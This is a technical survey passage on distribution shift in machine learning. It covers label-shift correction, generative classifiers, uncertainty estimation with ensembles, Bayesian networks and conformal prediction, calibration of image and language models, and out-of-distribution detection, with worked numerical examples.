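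Correcting for a change in class frequencies can slightly lower accuracy if they haven't changed. On artificial data with unchanged frequencies, EM lowered accuracy from 87.0% to 86.9%, so Saerens and colleagues recommend testing for a change first. *From matrix inversion to constraints* (2026) accounts for uncertainty by replacing the single estimate of the class weights with a confidence region that is valid for finite samples, but its guarantee still depends on the assumption of label shift.

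### How the correction fails silently

Now suppose prevalence stays at 10%, but specificity falls to 0.6 because a harmless virus has started to trigger the test. The test flags 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.9 = 45% of patients. The clinic does not know about the virus, so it solves 0.9q + 0.2(1 − q) = 0.45 and concludes about 36% are infected.

It then tells flagged patients that they have a 71% chance of infection, when the true figure is 20%. Without the correction it would have told them 33%, so the correction has made the error much larger. More unlabeled data would only make the clinic more certain of the wrong number. The clinic also can't detect the error from the calculation, because any flagged share between 20% and 90% corresponds to a possible prevalence.

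A few labels would expose the problem. If the clinic sent 50 flagged patients for a definitive test, it would expect about 36 infections but find about 10. *Anytime-Valid Confirmation of Label-Shift Corrections* (2026) formalizes this check. Its method compares a proposed correction with labeled outcomes as they arrive, and the user does not have to fix the sample size in advance.

### Is label shift easier to test than covariate shift?

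One argument for assuming label shift is that unlabeled data can contradict it, because the new inputs must be a mixture of the old classes with only the proportions changed. Covariate shift allows p(x) to change in any way, so no unlabeled inputs can conflict with that assumption.

The infection test has only two results, which is too few to contradict label shift. Suppose it also distinguishes strong positives from weak ones. Infected patients test strongly positive 60% of the time and weakly positive 30% of the time, while uninfected patients do so 5% and 15% of the time. If prevalence had really risen to 36%, about 25% of all results would be strong positives. If the virus causes only weak positives, the share of strong positives is 10.5%. In that case, no prevalence fits both the strong and the weak results, so the clinic can reject label shift without any labels. Lipton and colleagues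 suggest a more general check, which is to weight the training inputs by the estimated class ratios and see whether they match the test inputs to within sampling error.

But suppose the virus infects two in seven of the uninfected patients and gives them the same mix of results as the infection does. The unlabeled results then exactly match a prevalence of 36%, and collecting more of them cannot reveal the mistake. Label shift is therefore easier to refute than covariate shift, but unlabeled data cannot confirm either. A clinic whose data pass the check still needs some labels, or a good reason to think that the disease looks the same as before.

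Tasche (2026), in *Factorizable joint shift revisited*, studies a weaker assumption, that the weight p*(x,y)/p0(x,y) is a factor depending on x times a factor depending on y. This covers both covariate shift and label shift, and Tasche extends the EM method to it. However, given overlap, for any choice of the y factor there is an x factor that reproduces the distribution of test inputs exactly. Without further assumptions, unlabeled data therefore can neither test for this kind of shift nor determine the new class frequencies.

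### Why full generative models are more fragile

The label-shift methods above never model the inputs themselves, only what the classifier does with them. A full generative classifier models p(x|y), for example how X-rays of pneumonia look, and applies Bayes' rule to get p(y|x). A discriminative classifier learns p(y|x) directly. The generative model has more to get wrong, and its errors in describing the inputs can spoil its predictions. This is because

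log p(x,y) = log p(y|x) + log p(x)

and fitting a generative model by maximum likelihood maximizes the average of the whole sum. A correct model can maximize both terms at once. A wrong model may have to give up some accuracy about the labels to describe the inputs better.

Semi-supervised learning, which trains on a few labeled examples and many unlabeled ones, provides the clearest evidence. Cozman and Cohen (2006), in *Risks of Semi-Supervised Learning*, show that if a fraction λ of the examples have labels, the parameters θ converge to those that maximize

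λ · average of log p(x,y|θ) + (1 − λ) · average of log p(x|θ)

As unlabeled examples accumulate, λ shrinks and the second term dominates. This is harmless if the model is correct, because the true parameters maximize both terms. If the model is wrong, the classifier moves toward the parameters that best describe the inputs, and these may classify badly.

Their invented example is predicting a baby's sex from whether the mother craved chocolate and whether she gained less than 15 pounds. In the true process, sex affects craving, and craving affects weight gain. The best rule uses craving alone and is wrong 15% of the time. The model wrongly assumes that craving and weight gain are independent once the baby's sex is known. It still learns the best rule from labeled data alone, but adding a vast number of unlabeled examples raises its error to 22%.

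Craving and weight gain are strongly associated in the data, and the model can represent this association only through the baby's sex. It therefore exaggerates the link between sex and weight gain. It estimates that 78% of mothers of girls gain little weight, when the true figure is 60%, and that 7% of mothers of boys do, when the true figure is 25%. As a result, it predicts a girl for mothers who craved chocolate but gained little weight, although most of them are having boys.

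The same thing happens with real data. In *Semi-Supervised Learning of Mixture Models and Bayesian Networks*, Cozman, Cohen and Cirelo (2003) trained naive Bayes classifiers, which assume that inputs are independent given the class, on the Adult database, a standard benchmark. Unlabeled examples reduced the error when there were only 30 labeled ones, because almost any extra information helped, but increased it with larger labeled sets. The labeled and unlabeled examples came from the same distribution, so with a wrong model, unlabeled data can increase the error even without a shift.

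It is hard to predict whether unlabeled data will help or hurt. In one of Cozman and Cohen's bell-curve examples, the model leaves out a correlation of 0.8 between two inputs in one class, and adding unlabeled data raises the error from 7.4% to 8.1%. If the omitted correlation is −0.8, unlabeled data improve the classifier. Cozman and Cohen recommend training on the labeled data alone first, then adding the unlabeled data and treating any drop in performance as a sign that the model is wrong.

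### Generative classifiers built from diffusion and language models

Modern generative models describe images and text much better than naive Bayes, which is very crude. Li, Kumar and Pathak (2025), in *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions*, used such models as classifiers. For images, they trained a diffusion model, which learns to remove noise from a picture, with each picture's class as an input. To classify a new picture, they added noise to it, had the model predict that noise under each possible class, and chose the class with the smallest error. For text, they trained a language model on passages that each began with a class marker, and chose the class that made a new passage most probable.

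They trained every model from scratch and chose settings without using shifted data. The table gives accuracy on the shifted data, or on the subgroup where the model does worst. The middle column shows the best of three discriminative methods designed to reduce reliance on misleading cues.

| Benchmark | Ordinary classifier | Best of three remedies | Generative classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds (birds on unusual backgrounds) | 32.2% | 32.9% | 79.4% |
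| CelebA (hair color, rare groups) | 50.5% | 68.9% | 69.4% |
| Camelyon (tissue slides from a new hospital) | 78.3% | 78.3% | 90.8% |
| FMoW (satellite images from a new period, worst region) | 27.5% | 31.8% | 35.8% |
| CivilComments (toxic comments, worst group) | 53.3% | 58.1% | 61.4% |

On three of the five benchmarks, the generative classifiers were also more accurate on familiar data. On CivilComments, however, their accuracy on familiar data was 79.8%, compared with 90.6% for the ordinary classifier, which is a large loss for a gain of 8 points on the worst group.

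Li and colleagues attribute these gains to training. An ordinary discriminative classifier can get most examples right with a shortcut, such as the background behind a bird, and then has little left to learn from them. A generative model has to describe the whole input, so it keeps learning about the bird. Their measurements on CivilComments support this explanation, since the training signal from typical examples quickly vanished in the discriminative model but not in the generative one. Label shift does not explain the gains, because it assumes that p(x|y) stays fixed, and p(x|y) changes when the mix of subgroups within a class changes.

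These results are compatible with Cozman and Cohen's because every training example had a label and a diffusion model can represent far more than naive Bayes can. Li and colleagues also use a simple model to show how the generative advantage can reverse. They compared linear discriminant analysis, a classical generative method, with logistic regression on data with one reliable feature, one misleading feature and many irrelevant ones. When the reliable feature had a standard deviation of 0.15 within each class, linear discriminant analysis almost ignored the misleading feature after 16 examples, while logistic regression needed thousands to do so. At a standard deviation of 0.6, linear discriminant analysis was consistently worse than logistic regression on both familiar and shifted data.

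In principle, a generative classifier can also handle label shift easily, because the class frequencies are a separate term in Bayes' rule. But *Your VAR Model is Secretly an Efficient and Explainable Generative Classifier* (2025) points out that users commonly assume all classes are equally frequent. Replacing that assumption with estimated frequencies may not work well for diffusion models, since the noise-prediction error is only a rough substitute for log p(x|y). A generative classifier also has to evaluate each input once for every class, and diffusion models need several evaluations per class. Li and colleagues consider the amount of computation currently required impractically high.

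*Generative or Discriminative?* (Kasa, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments in which the advantage did not carry over to noisy text. Kasa and colleagues ran 2,835 training experiments on nine text datasets, then measured how much random corruption lowered a model's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, by 10%. Among their largest models, the discriminative one tolerated having 32% of the words or word fragments replaced, and the language model used as a generative classifier tolerated 29%. For deletions, the figures were 51% and 38%. Random corruption is a different test from a misleading cue, and the paper warns that its findings may not extend to covariate or concept shift. The text diffusion model tolerated the most corruption, with 36% replaced or 54% deleted, probably because it learns by restoring corrupted text. But it classifies by filling in a missing label, without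 comparing p(x|y) across classes.

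## How can a model know how uncertain to be on new data?

A prediction can be uncertain because the outcome is noisy or because the training set was too small to determine the model precisely. Two patients with identical X-rays may have different diagnoses, and more data will not change that. Researchers often call this aleatoric uncertainty, and they call the uncertainty due to finite data epistemic. Epistemic uncertainty shrinks as the training set grows. It also depends on where a new input lies relative to the training inputs, so a method that measured it well could warn the user when the inputs shift.

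### Linear regression with a right and a wrong model

Suppose y = a + bx plus noise of variance σ², and a developer fits a line by least squares to n examples whose inputs have mean 0 and variance 1. Across possible training sets, the height of the fitted line at x has variance

σ²(1 + x²)/n

The 1 comes from error in the line's overall height and the x² from error in its slope, which matters more the farther x is from the center. A new outcome also has its own noise, so its variance around the prediction is σ² + σ²(1 + x²)/n. With σ = 1 and 100 examples, the standard error of the line (the square root of its variance) is 0.10 at x = 0, 0.32 at x = 3 and 1.0 at x = 10, where it is as large as the noise. With 10,000 examples, it is only 0.10 at x = 10. If the true relation is a line, the prediction intervals widen at the right rate as inputs move away from the training data.

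This fails when the model family is wrong. For example, the straight line fitted to y = x² on [0,1] is about 2.17 too low at x = 2, but the usual formula treats the curvature as noise and gives a standard error of only about 0.39/√n there.

| Training examples | Standard error at x = 2 | Actual error | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.039 | 2.17 | 55 |
| 10,000 | 0.0039 | 2.17 | 550 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.00039 | 2.17 | 5,500 |

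The standard error measures how much the fitted line would vary from one training set to another. Large training sets all give nearly the same line, so the standard error goes to zero even though the line is wrong.

A wrong model can even have a smaller standard error than a correct one. With 10,000 examples and label noise of variance 1, the standard error at x = 2 is 0.05 for the line and 0.30 for a quadratic, the correct family. The quadratic's is larger because its curvature also has to be estimated, and the data on [0,1] don't determine it exactly. A developer who preferred the narrower interval would choose the line, which is off by 2.17 at x = 2.

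### The bootstrap and deep ensembles

Most models have no simple formula for the standard error, but the developer can estimate it with the bootstrap, which trains the model repeatedly on resampled data. The developer draws n examples at random from the n training examples, with replacement, so some appear several times and about 37% do not appear at all. The developer trains a model on this sample, repeats this many times, and uses the spread of the models' predictions at x as the finite-data uncertainty. For the line fitted to x², the spread at x = 2 is about 0.49/√n. This is slightly more than the formula gives, because the bootstrap does not assume that the line's errors are equally large everywhere, but it also goes to zero as n grows.

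Neural networks have another source of variation. Two networks that start from different random weights end up different even if they train on the same data. Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016), in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, turned this into a method. They train several networks, five by default, on the full training set, each with its own starting weights and its own random order of examples. In classification, they average the networks' probabilities. In regression, each network m outputs a mean μₘ and a noise variance σₘ², and the ensemble's variance is

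average of σₘ² + (average of μₘ² − square of the average μₘ)

The first term estimates the noise, and the part in parentheses measures how much the networks' means differ. Suppose all five networks estimate a noise variance of 1. If their means at a familiar input are 4.9, 5, 5, 5 and 5.1, the total variance is 1.004. If their means at an unfamiliar input are 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9, the total variance is 9.

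Combining this with the bootstrap made the networks worse in Lakshminarayanan and colleagues' experiments, probably because each network then trained on only about 63% of the distinct examples. *Why M Heads are Better than One* (2015) likewise found that bootstrap samples improved image classifiers less than random starting weights did, and it also found signs of poor calibration.

Without the bootstrap, however, every network trains on the same labels, so the spread of their predictions does not measure how much the predictions would change with different labels. *Confident Neural Network Regression with Bootstrapped Deep Ensembles* (2022) measured this effect by training 50 networks on one set of noisy labels and another 50 on freshly drawn labels. With fewer than 5,000 training examples, the noise in the labels caused most of the total variance. A standard deep ensemble therefore tends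 to understate finite-data uncertainty when the training set is small.

Lakshminarayanan and colleagues expect ensembles to have an advantage when the truth lies outside the model family, because a combination of models can be more powerful than any one of them. This is plausible for networks, but an average of straight lines is still a straight line, and five lines fitted to x² agree almost perfectly at x = 2. Networks can fail in the same way. If every member of an ensemble has learned to recognize birds by their backgrounds, all of them will give the same wrong label to a bird in an unusual place.

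### Bayesian neural networks

A Bayesian neural network starts with a prior, a probability distribution over the weights before any training. The training data turn the prior into a posterior, which gives more probability to weights that fit the data:

posterior of the weights ∝ prior × probability of the training labels given the weights

A Bayesian model predicts by averaging the predictions of all possible settings of the weights, in proportion to their posterior probability. In theory this fully covers the uncertainty that comes from having finite data, because every setting that fits the data contributes. The exact average is impossible to compute for a neural network, so people approximate it. The standard alternative is to use only the most probable setting, known as the maximum a posteriori (MAP) solution, which ordinary training with an L2 penalty approximates.

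Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues (2021) show in *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift* that approximating the Bayesian average more closely can make predictions worse under shift, which is a reason to doubt that the average is the ideal. They used Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which approximates the posterior closely but takes a lot of computation. On ordinary test images from CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, the Bayesian average was over 5 points more accurate than a single MAP network. On heavily pixelated versions of the images, the Bayesian average was right 44% of the time and the MAP network 69%.

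Their explanation is easiest to see with handwritten digits. In the MNIST dataset, many pixels near the border are black in every training image, so their value is always zero. The first layer multiplies each pixel by a weight, and a weight that always multiplies zero has no effect on the training predictions. Its posterior is therefore the same as its prior, usually a bell curve around zero. MAP training sets such a weight to zero, because the prior is highest there, but the Bayesian average includes networks with random values for it. If noise brightens these border pixels when the model is used on new images, they have no effect on the MAP network, but each network in the Bayesian average multiplies them by random weights and passes the result to the next layer.

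The same problem arises whenever some linear combination of the inputs is constant across the training set. Izmailov and colleagues checked this by adding noise to MNIST test images in the 50 directions in which the training images varied least. The MAP network was very robust to this noise, but the Bayesian average was not. With noise in the 50 directions of greatest variation, the two were about equally robust. Deep ensembles avoid the problem because they average several approximate MAP solutions. On foggy or brightened MNIST digits, one Bayesian network did no better than random guessing, while a deep ensemble of ten networks stayed above 90% accuracy.

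One could defend the Bayesian average here, since the training data contain no information about what a lit border pixel means and a wide range of weights is a fair summary of that evidence. But we have good reason to think that these pixels are irrelevant to reading a digit, and the usual prior leaves this out. The omission matters only when the test inputs vary in new directions.

Izmailov and colleagues therefore propose a prior that keeps first-layer weights close to zero in directions where the training inputs hardly vary. This prior made Bayesian networks competitive with deep ensembles, especially on images from a different source, but on one set of images with altered contrast the Bayesian average remained worse than a single MAP network. The prior also makes an assumption about the shift, which is right for noise in the corner of a picture but would be wrong for a sign of disease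 that no training patient had. The experiments are limited to small models and datasets because Hamiltonian Monte Carlo requires so much computation.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and colleagues pioneered in the 1990s, guarantees how often an interval contains the true outcome, even if the model is wrong. The fast version works as follows:

1. Train a model f on part of the labeled data.
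2. Calculate its errors |y − f(x)| on n other labeled examples, the calibration set.
3. For 90% coverage, sort these errors and take the one with rank 0.9(n + 1), rounded up. With 99 examples, this is the 90th smallest.
4. For a new input x, predict f(x) plus or minus that error.

The guarantee requires exchangeability, which means that every ordering of the calibration examples and the new one is equally likely. Independent draws from a single distribution are exchangeable. With 99 calibration examples, the new example's error is then equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100, so it is among the 90 smallest with probability 90%. In general, with n calibration examples and a target of 1 − α, the interval contains the outcome with probability at least 1 − α and, if no errors are tied, at most 1 − α + 1/(n + 1).

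This probability is an average over inputs and calibration sets. A 90% interval could cover 95% of outcomes for the most common nine tenths of patients and only 45% for the rest.

With a large calibration set from [0,1], the 90% interval for the line fitted to x² is the line's prediction plus or minus 0.12. This interval covers 90% of new points on [0,1], even though the model is wrong. It covers none on [1,2], because the new points are not exchangeable with the calibration points and the line's error there is never below 0.17.

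Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, extended the method with importance weights. Step 3 above gives every calibration error an equal share. In the weighted version, calibration example i gets the share

w(xᵢ) / [w(x₁) + … + w(xₙ) + w(x)]

where w = p*/p0 and x is the new input. The remaining share, w(x) divided by the same total, goes to an infinitely large error, to allow for the new outcome being far from the prediction. The interval's half-width is the smallest error at which the shares add up to 90%. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) points out that the interval shrinks if the shift makes easy inputs more common and grows if it makes hard ones more common. The 90% guarantee holds again, provided that covariate shift holds, p0 is positive wherever p* is, and the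 weights are correct. The same approach works for label shift with weights based on the class frequencies, as *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) explains.

Tibshirani and colleagues tested the method on 1,503 measurements of airfoil noise, with five input variables. In each of 5,000 trials, they fitted a linear regression to a quarter of the data, calibrated on another quarter and tested on the remaining half. They also drew a shifted test set that favored certain inputs. Ordinary 90% intervals covered 90.2% of outcomes without the shift and 82.2% with it. Weighted intervals that used the true weights covered 90.8% of the shifted outcomes, but their coverage varied more from trial to trial because weighting reduces the effective sample size. In practice, the developer has to estimate the weights, and errors in the estimates weaken the guarantee.

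If the shift is large, the weighted interval can be infinitely wide, which happens whenever the new input's own share of the total weight exceeds 10%. In the bell-curve example where the mean moves from 0 to 3, about three quarters of test inputs get an infinite interval if the weights of 100 calibration examples add up to their expected total of 100. An infinite interval is useless as a prediction, but it is a sign that the calibration data contain too little information about the input.

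Users normally have only one calibration set, so they may want a guarantee that holds for nearly every individual calibration set. *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift* (2026) develops such guarantees and gives an example in which the largest weight is misleading. The weight is about 21 in one region and 0.99 everywhere else. A bound based on the largest weight treats the calibration set as if it were 21 times smaller. But the region contains only about one in 2,000 training inputs, so the effective sample size from the earlier formula is only about 1.2 times smaller than the calibration set.

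If p(y|x) changes but p(x) does not, all the weights equal 1, so the interval stays the same no matter how often it now misses the true y.

### How calibration holds up in experiments

The usual measure of a classifier's calibration is expected calibration error (ECE). One groups the predictions by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps, weighted by group size. If a model is always 80% confident and is right 70% of the time, its ECE is 0.10. A low ECE does not make a model useful, because a model that predicts the overall class frequencies for every input is perfectly calibrated.

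*Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (2019), by Ovadia, Nado and colleagues, is the classic comparison. They trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10 and the much larger ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, then tested them on images with 16 kinds of distortion at five levels of severity. They also trained models on newsgroup posts and on 37 million online advertising records, and shifted the advertising data by replacing categories with random ones. The methods they tested included ensembles of ten networks, dropout and temperature scaling. Dropout here means switching off random units during prediction and averaging the results. Temperature scaling divides a network's raw scores by a constant chosen to make its confidence match its accuracy on held-out data from the training distribution.

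The table gives the median ECE over the shifted datasets, with the upper quartile in parentheses.

| Method | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet | Ad clicks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 0.127 (0.288) | 0.102 (0.164) | 0.097 (0.135) |
| Temperature scaling | 0.049 (0.180) | 0.072 (0.129) | 0.113 (0.149) |
| Dropout | 0.034 (0.174) | 0.043 (0.109) | 0.085 (0.116) |
| Ensemble of ten | 0.037 (0.110) | 0.032 (0.053) | 0.100 (0.141) |

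Calibration got worse with every method as the shift grew. Temperature scaling worked well on unshifted images, but a constant that fits p0 may not fit p*. On the advertising data, temperature scaling was worse than no correction. Ensembles did best on the more severe image distortions. Networks with twice as many filters were no better calibrated than the originals, so the ensembles' extra parameters do not fully explain their advantage. An ensemble of five networks gave most of the benefit. On the advertising data, ensembles had about the same ECE as an ordinary network but were better by most other measures. Artificial distortions may not resemble the shifts that a hospital or a speech recognizer encounters.

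*The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026), a survey of fast decision-making models, cites a finding by Li and Yang that recalibration with as few as 50 labeled examples from the new distribution p* can recover most of the lost calibration. This is plausible for a model that is overconfident at every level of confidence. But at an accuracy of 70%, 50 labels measure accuracy only to within about 13 percentage points, so they are too few to check whether each level of confidence is right.

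### Language models

A language model's confidence can be the probability it gives to the words of its answer, a number it states, or the agreement among several of its answers. All of these measures can become less reliable under shift. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) calibrates models on mathematics problems in one group of languages, such as the Romance languages, and tests them on problems in others. Its main method had an average expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.08, compared with 0.14 for the models' raw word probabilities. But a variant that was well calibrated on familiar data did worse than the raw probabilities when the type of mathematics problem changed. The paper also gives a guarantee that makes no assumption about the shape of the distribution, though it notes that the guarantee no longer applies under shift.

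Training a model to state its confidence on one kind of data improves its calibration on other kinds to some extent. *CALIBER* (2026) trains models to give a confidence both before and after they reason about a question. Training on mathematics problems also improved calibration on difficult science questions and on trivia. The stated confidence still deviated from the actual accuracy on those questions, and the paper calls calibration on new distributions a remaining challenge. *Do Not Train Away Uncertainty* (2026) fine-tuned Llama3-8B, a small language model, on easy science questions and reports that its method kept the model well calibrated on harder science questions and on common-sense questions. The method also had a lower expected calibration error (ECE) than most alternatives on CIFAR images at every level of distortion. These papers test their own methods on only a few shifts,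 so their evidence is weaker than that of a broad comparison like Ovadia and colleagues'.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* reports that larger language models tend to be better calibrated than smaller ones before reinforcement learning from human feedback, which makes models more helpful by training them on people's judgments of their answers. It also reports that this training makes calibration worse at every model size.

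Tests of current models show how often they guess when they do not know a fact. *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a benchmark from the independent testing firm Artificial Analysis, asks factual questions in fields such as law, health and software engineering, and lets the model decline to answer. The firm defines the hallucination rate as the share of wrong answers among all responses that were not correct, including partial answers and refusals. In November 2026 the rate was 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) gives October rates of 50% for Claude Opus 5.5 at maximum effort, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon at high effort and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

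This does not directly test distribution shift, because it does not compare questions that resemble the training data with questions that do not. It also records only whether a model answers, not how confident it is. The rate covers only the questions that a model did not answer correctly. Gemini 4 Carbon answered 58% of all questions correctly, so its rate of 11% applies to the other 42%, or about 5% of all questions. At medium effort its rate was only 4%, so a single model's tendency to guess depends on its settings.

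## Can a wrong model or an unfamiliar input be detected?

A model's uncertainty estimates are least reliable when the model family is wrong or the inputs are unlike the training data, so developers also test for these problems directly. These tests cover four questions, which need different data.

| Question | Data needed | Answerable without labels from p*? |
|---|---|---|
| Is the model family wrong? | Labeled training data | Yes, but only where there are training inputs |
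| Have the inputs changed? | Unlabeled inputs from p0 and p* | Yes |
| Is this one input unfamiliar? | Training data and the input | In part, because novelty has no single definition |
| Has performance fallen? | Labeled examples from p* | Only with an assumption that replaces the labels |

Detecting an unfamiliar input is different from detecting a wrong model. A new scanner may change every X-ray without making any diagnosis harder, while a new diagnostic criterion may make a predictor wrong about X-rays that look the same as before.

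### Testing the model family

White (1982), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Misspecified Models*, asked what happens to maximum likelihood when the family does not contain the truth, and whether the fitted model can reveal the problem. The paper's information matrix test compares two matrices, both calculated at the fitted parameters:

A = average second-derivative matrix of the loss

B = average of the loss's gradient multiplied by its own transpose

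When the model has a single parameter, B is the average squared slope of the loss. If the model family contains the true distribution, A and B are equal apart from sampling error, so a large gap between them is evidence of misspecification.

Suppose a developer models y as a bell curve with an unknown mean and a variance fixed at 1. Then A is 1 and B is the actual variance of the data. If that variance is 4, the test soon rejects the model. If the data are skewed but have variance 1, A and B are equal and the test misses the error, so passing the test does not show that a model is correct.

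The test can also need a lot of data. For the straight line fitted to y = x² on [0,1], with normal noise of known variance 1, corresponding entries of A and B differ by at most 1/180. That gap reaches two standard errors only at about 260,000 examples. A developer who suspects curvature can instead add an x² term and check whether its coefficient is zero, which takes about 720 examples.

*New Directions in Information Matrix Testing* (Golden, Henley and colleagues, 2013), a chapter White co-wrote, reports the same difficulty in practice. In earlier simulations, White's original test and a popular shortcut both behaved erratically unless samples were very large. One suspected reason is the number of distinct matrix entries to compare, which is k(k + 1)/2 for a model with k parameters, or 5,050 when k is 100. The chapter instead compares a few summaries of the matrices, such as the sum or product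 of their eigenvalues. These narrower tests worked well on simulated epidemiological data of ordinary size. The theory still assumes that fitting converges to one best setting of the parameters, which large neural networks generally do not have.

Comparing fits with and without importance weighting provides another test. If the model family is correct, both fits converge to the same parameters, so a gap larger than sampling error means that something is wrong. In the earlier example with training inputs on [0,2] and test inputs on [1,2], the unweighted line fitted to x² has a slope of 2 and the weighted line has a slope of 3. With noise variance 1, this gap reaches two standard errors at about 84 examples. The website Healthcare Economist, summarizing work by Gary Solon and co-authors, recommends reporting both estimates for this reason. Econometricians also have tests for models that imply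 more moment conditions than are needed to estimate their parameters.

Agreement between the weighted and unweighted fits is weaker evidence than disagreement. *Association of glycemic status and segmental left ventricular wall thickness* describes a sample of heart scans in which 26% of people had prediabetes, compared with 12% of the wider cohort. Weighting for this made little difference to the estimates, and the researchers took that as a sign that their model was correct. But a wrong model can also give similar estimates under some weights. For example, if a line is fitted to x² on [0,1] with weights symmetric around the middle of the interval, its slope is always exactly 1, so comparing the slopes would not reveal that the true relationship is curved.

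Neither the information matrix test nor the weighting comparison can find an error where there are no training data. Suppose the true relation is a straight line up to x = 1 and bends sharply after that. A line fitted on [0,1] passes every test at any sample size but predicts badly on [1,2]. The weighting comparison cannot be done for [1,2], because every training example has a weight of zero.

### Testing whether the inputs have changed

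A two-sample test starts from the hypothesis that two sets of inputs come from the same distribution. The developer calculates a measure of the difference between the sets, then shuffles the inputs between them many times and recalculates the measure each time. If the original difference is larger than nearly all the shuffled ones, the developer rejects the hypothesis. The measure can be the difference in averages or the accuracy of a classifier that tries to tell the sets apart. A popular choice is the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), the largest difference between the two sets in the average value of any function from a chosen family of smooth functions.

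The clinic could easily detect its January shift. If 125 of 1,000 training X-rays have a shadow and 35 of the first 100 January X-rays do, the two rates differ by about six standard errors. But the clinic could not tell from this whether the predictor's error is now 11%, 14% or 26%, because all three explanations in the earlier table involve the same change in the inputs.

With enough data, the test also detects changes too small to matter. Suppose the clinic had a million X-rays from each period and the share with a shadow rose from 12.5% to 13%. The difference would exceed ten standard errors, but under covariate shift the predictor's error would rise only from 6.5% to 6.7%. No test on the inputs can detect a change in p(y|x) that leaves p(x) unchanged, even though such a change can ruin the predictor.

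Comparing whole distributions is also impractical when there are many input variables. *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift* (Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan, 2023) points out that even in simple cases, the number of samples needed can grow exponentially with the number of variables. Practical tests therefore compare selected features and can miss changes in the others.

### Scoring single inputs

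To warn that a patient's data are unfamiliar, a system must score that individual input, a task called out-of-distribution detection. Most methods compute the score from a classifier already trained on familiar classes.

The simplest score is the classifier's highest class probability. A network produces a raw score z for each class, and the softmax function converts these into probabilities:

probability of class k = exp(z_k) / sum of exp(z_j) over all classes j

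Raw scores of 5, 1 and 0 give a top probability of 0.98, so the detector accepts the input as familiar. Raw scores of 1, 1 and 0 give 0.42, so the detector flags the input as unfamiliar.

The Mahalanobis score uses the network's features instead, which are the numbers in its last layer before the raw scores. The developer fits a bell curve to each class's features, with mean μ_c and covariance Σ. If e(x) is the feature vector of a new input x, its score is the smallest value over the classes of

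(e(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (e(x) − μ_c)

The covariance makes the distance relative to normal variation. If one feature has a standard deviation of 1 and another has 0.1, being off by 1 adds 1 to the score for the first feature and 100 for the second.

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, argue that neither score measures whether an input comes from a different distribution. Low confidence means that the classifier gives no known class a clearly higher score than the others, while a large feature distance means that the input has unusual values on features that help separate those classes.

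Their clearest example is a network trained on pictures of airplanes, cats and trucks, which was 95% accurate on these classes. When they added pictures of dogs, the Mahalanobis score detected them with an AUROC of 0.537. AUROC, another name for AUC, measures here how well the score ranks dogs as more novel than familiar pictures, so the result was little better than guessing. The network had learned features that separate cats from vehicles, and dogs have nearly the same values as cats on those features because nothing in training rewarded telling the two apart.

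Li and colleagues tested how much of the problem better scoring could fix. For each of four networks trained on the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, they trained an "oracle", a linear classifier that learns from the features of both familiar and unfamiliar images. A real detector never has both to learn from. Even the oracle could not fully separate the two on difficult datasets. They call its remaining error irreducible, which is slightly too strong because a nonlinear oracle might do better, but the error is a reasonable estimate of what the features allow.

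They also used the unfamiliar images to select the most helpful directions in feature space, which raised the Mahalanobis score's AUROC by more than 10 percentage points on average. But the best directions for one unfamiliar dataset made detection worse on others, so a developer who doesn't know what kind of unfamiliar input to expect can't choose the best directions in advance.

Confidence scores can fail to separate familiar inputs from unfamiliar ones. ImageNet photographs that contain several objects produce low confidence even though they are familiar, and the AUROC for separating them from unfamiliar images was only about 0.6. Across 14 networks, thresholds that accepted 95% of familiar images also accepted more than 60% of unfamiliar ones on average. A language model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another accepted over 95% of examples from a second dataset, SNLI,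 as familiar. This may be correct, because SNLI poses the same task with different sentences.

### Proposed repairs

Li and colleagues tested most of the usual fixes and found that larger networks and more training data helped, but slowly. A very large vision model trained on internet-scale data still had more than 5% irreducible error on the hardest ImageNet comparison, and the best available score did worse than the oracle.

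Training a network to be uncertain on a set of extra images improved detection of most new classes, but lowered accuracy by over 10% on familiar classes whose appearance had changed. Adding an "other" class worked only for new classes similar to its examples. A network with cups and skyscrapers as its "other" examples recognized bottles and cans as unfamiliar, but not hamsters or mice, which resembled its familiar class of porcupines.

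They object to ensembles and Bayesian methods because finite-data uncertainty vanishes as the training set grows, while unfamiliar inputs continue to exist. In their experiment with a Bayesian last layer, detection got worse with more data. But the argument alone doesn't show that detection must fail, because detection only requires unfamiliar inputs to get higher uncertainty scores than familiar ones. In the earlier regression where the linear model is correct, the standard error at x = 10 is about ten times that at x = 0 for any sample size, so x = 10 always ranks higher. The two inputs become harder to tell apart when the score also includes the noise. With 10,000 examples and noise variance 1, the total standard deviation is 1.005 at x = 10 and 1.000 at x = 0, and slight variation in the noise level across inputs could hide that difference.

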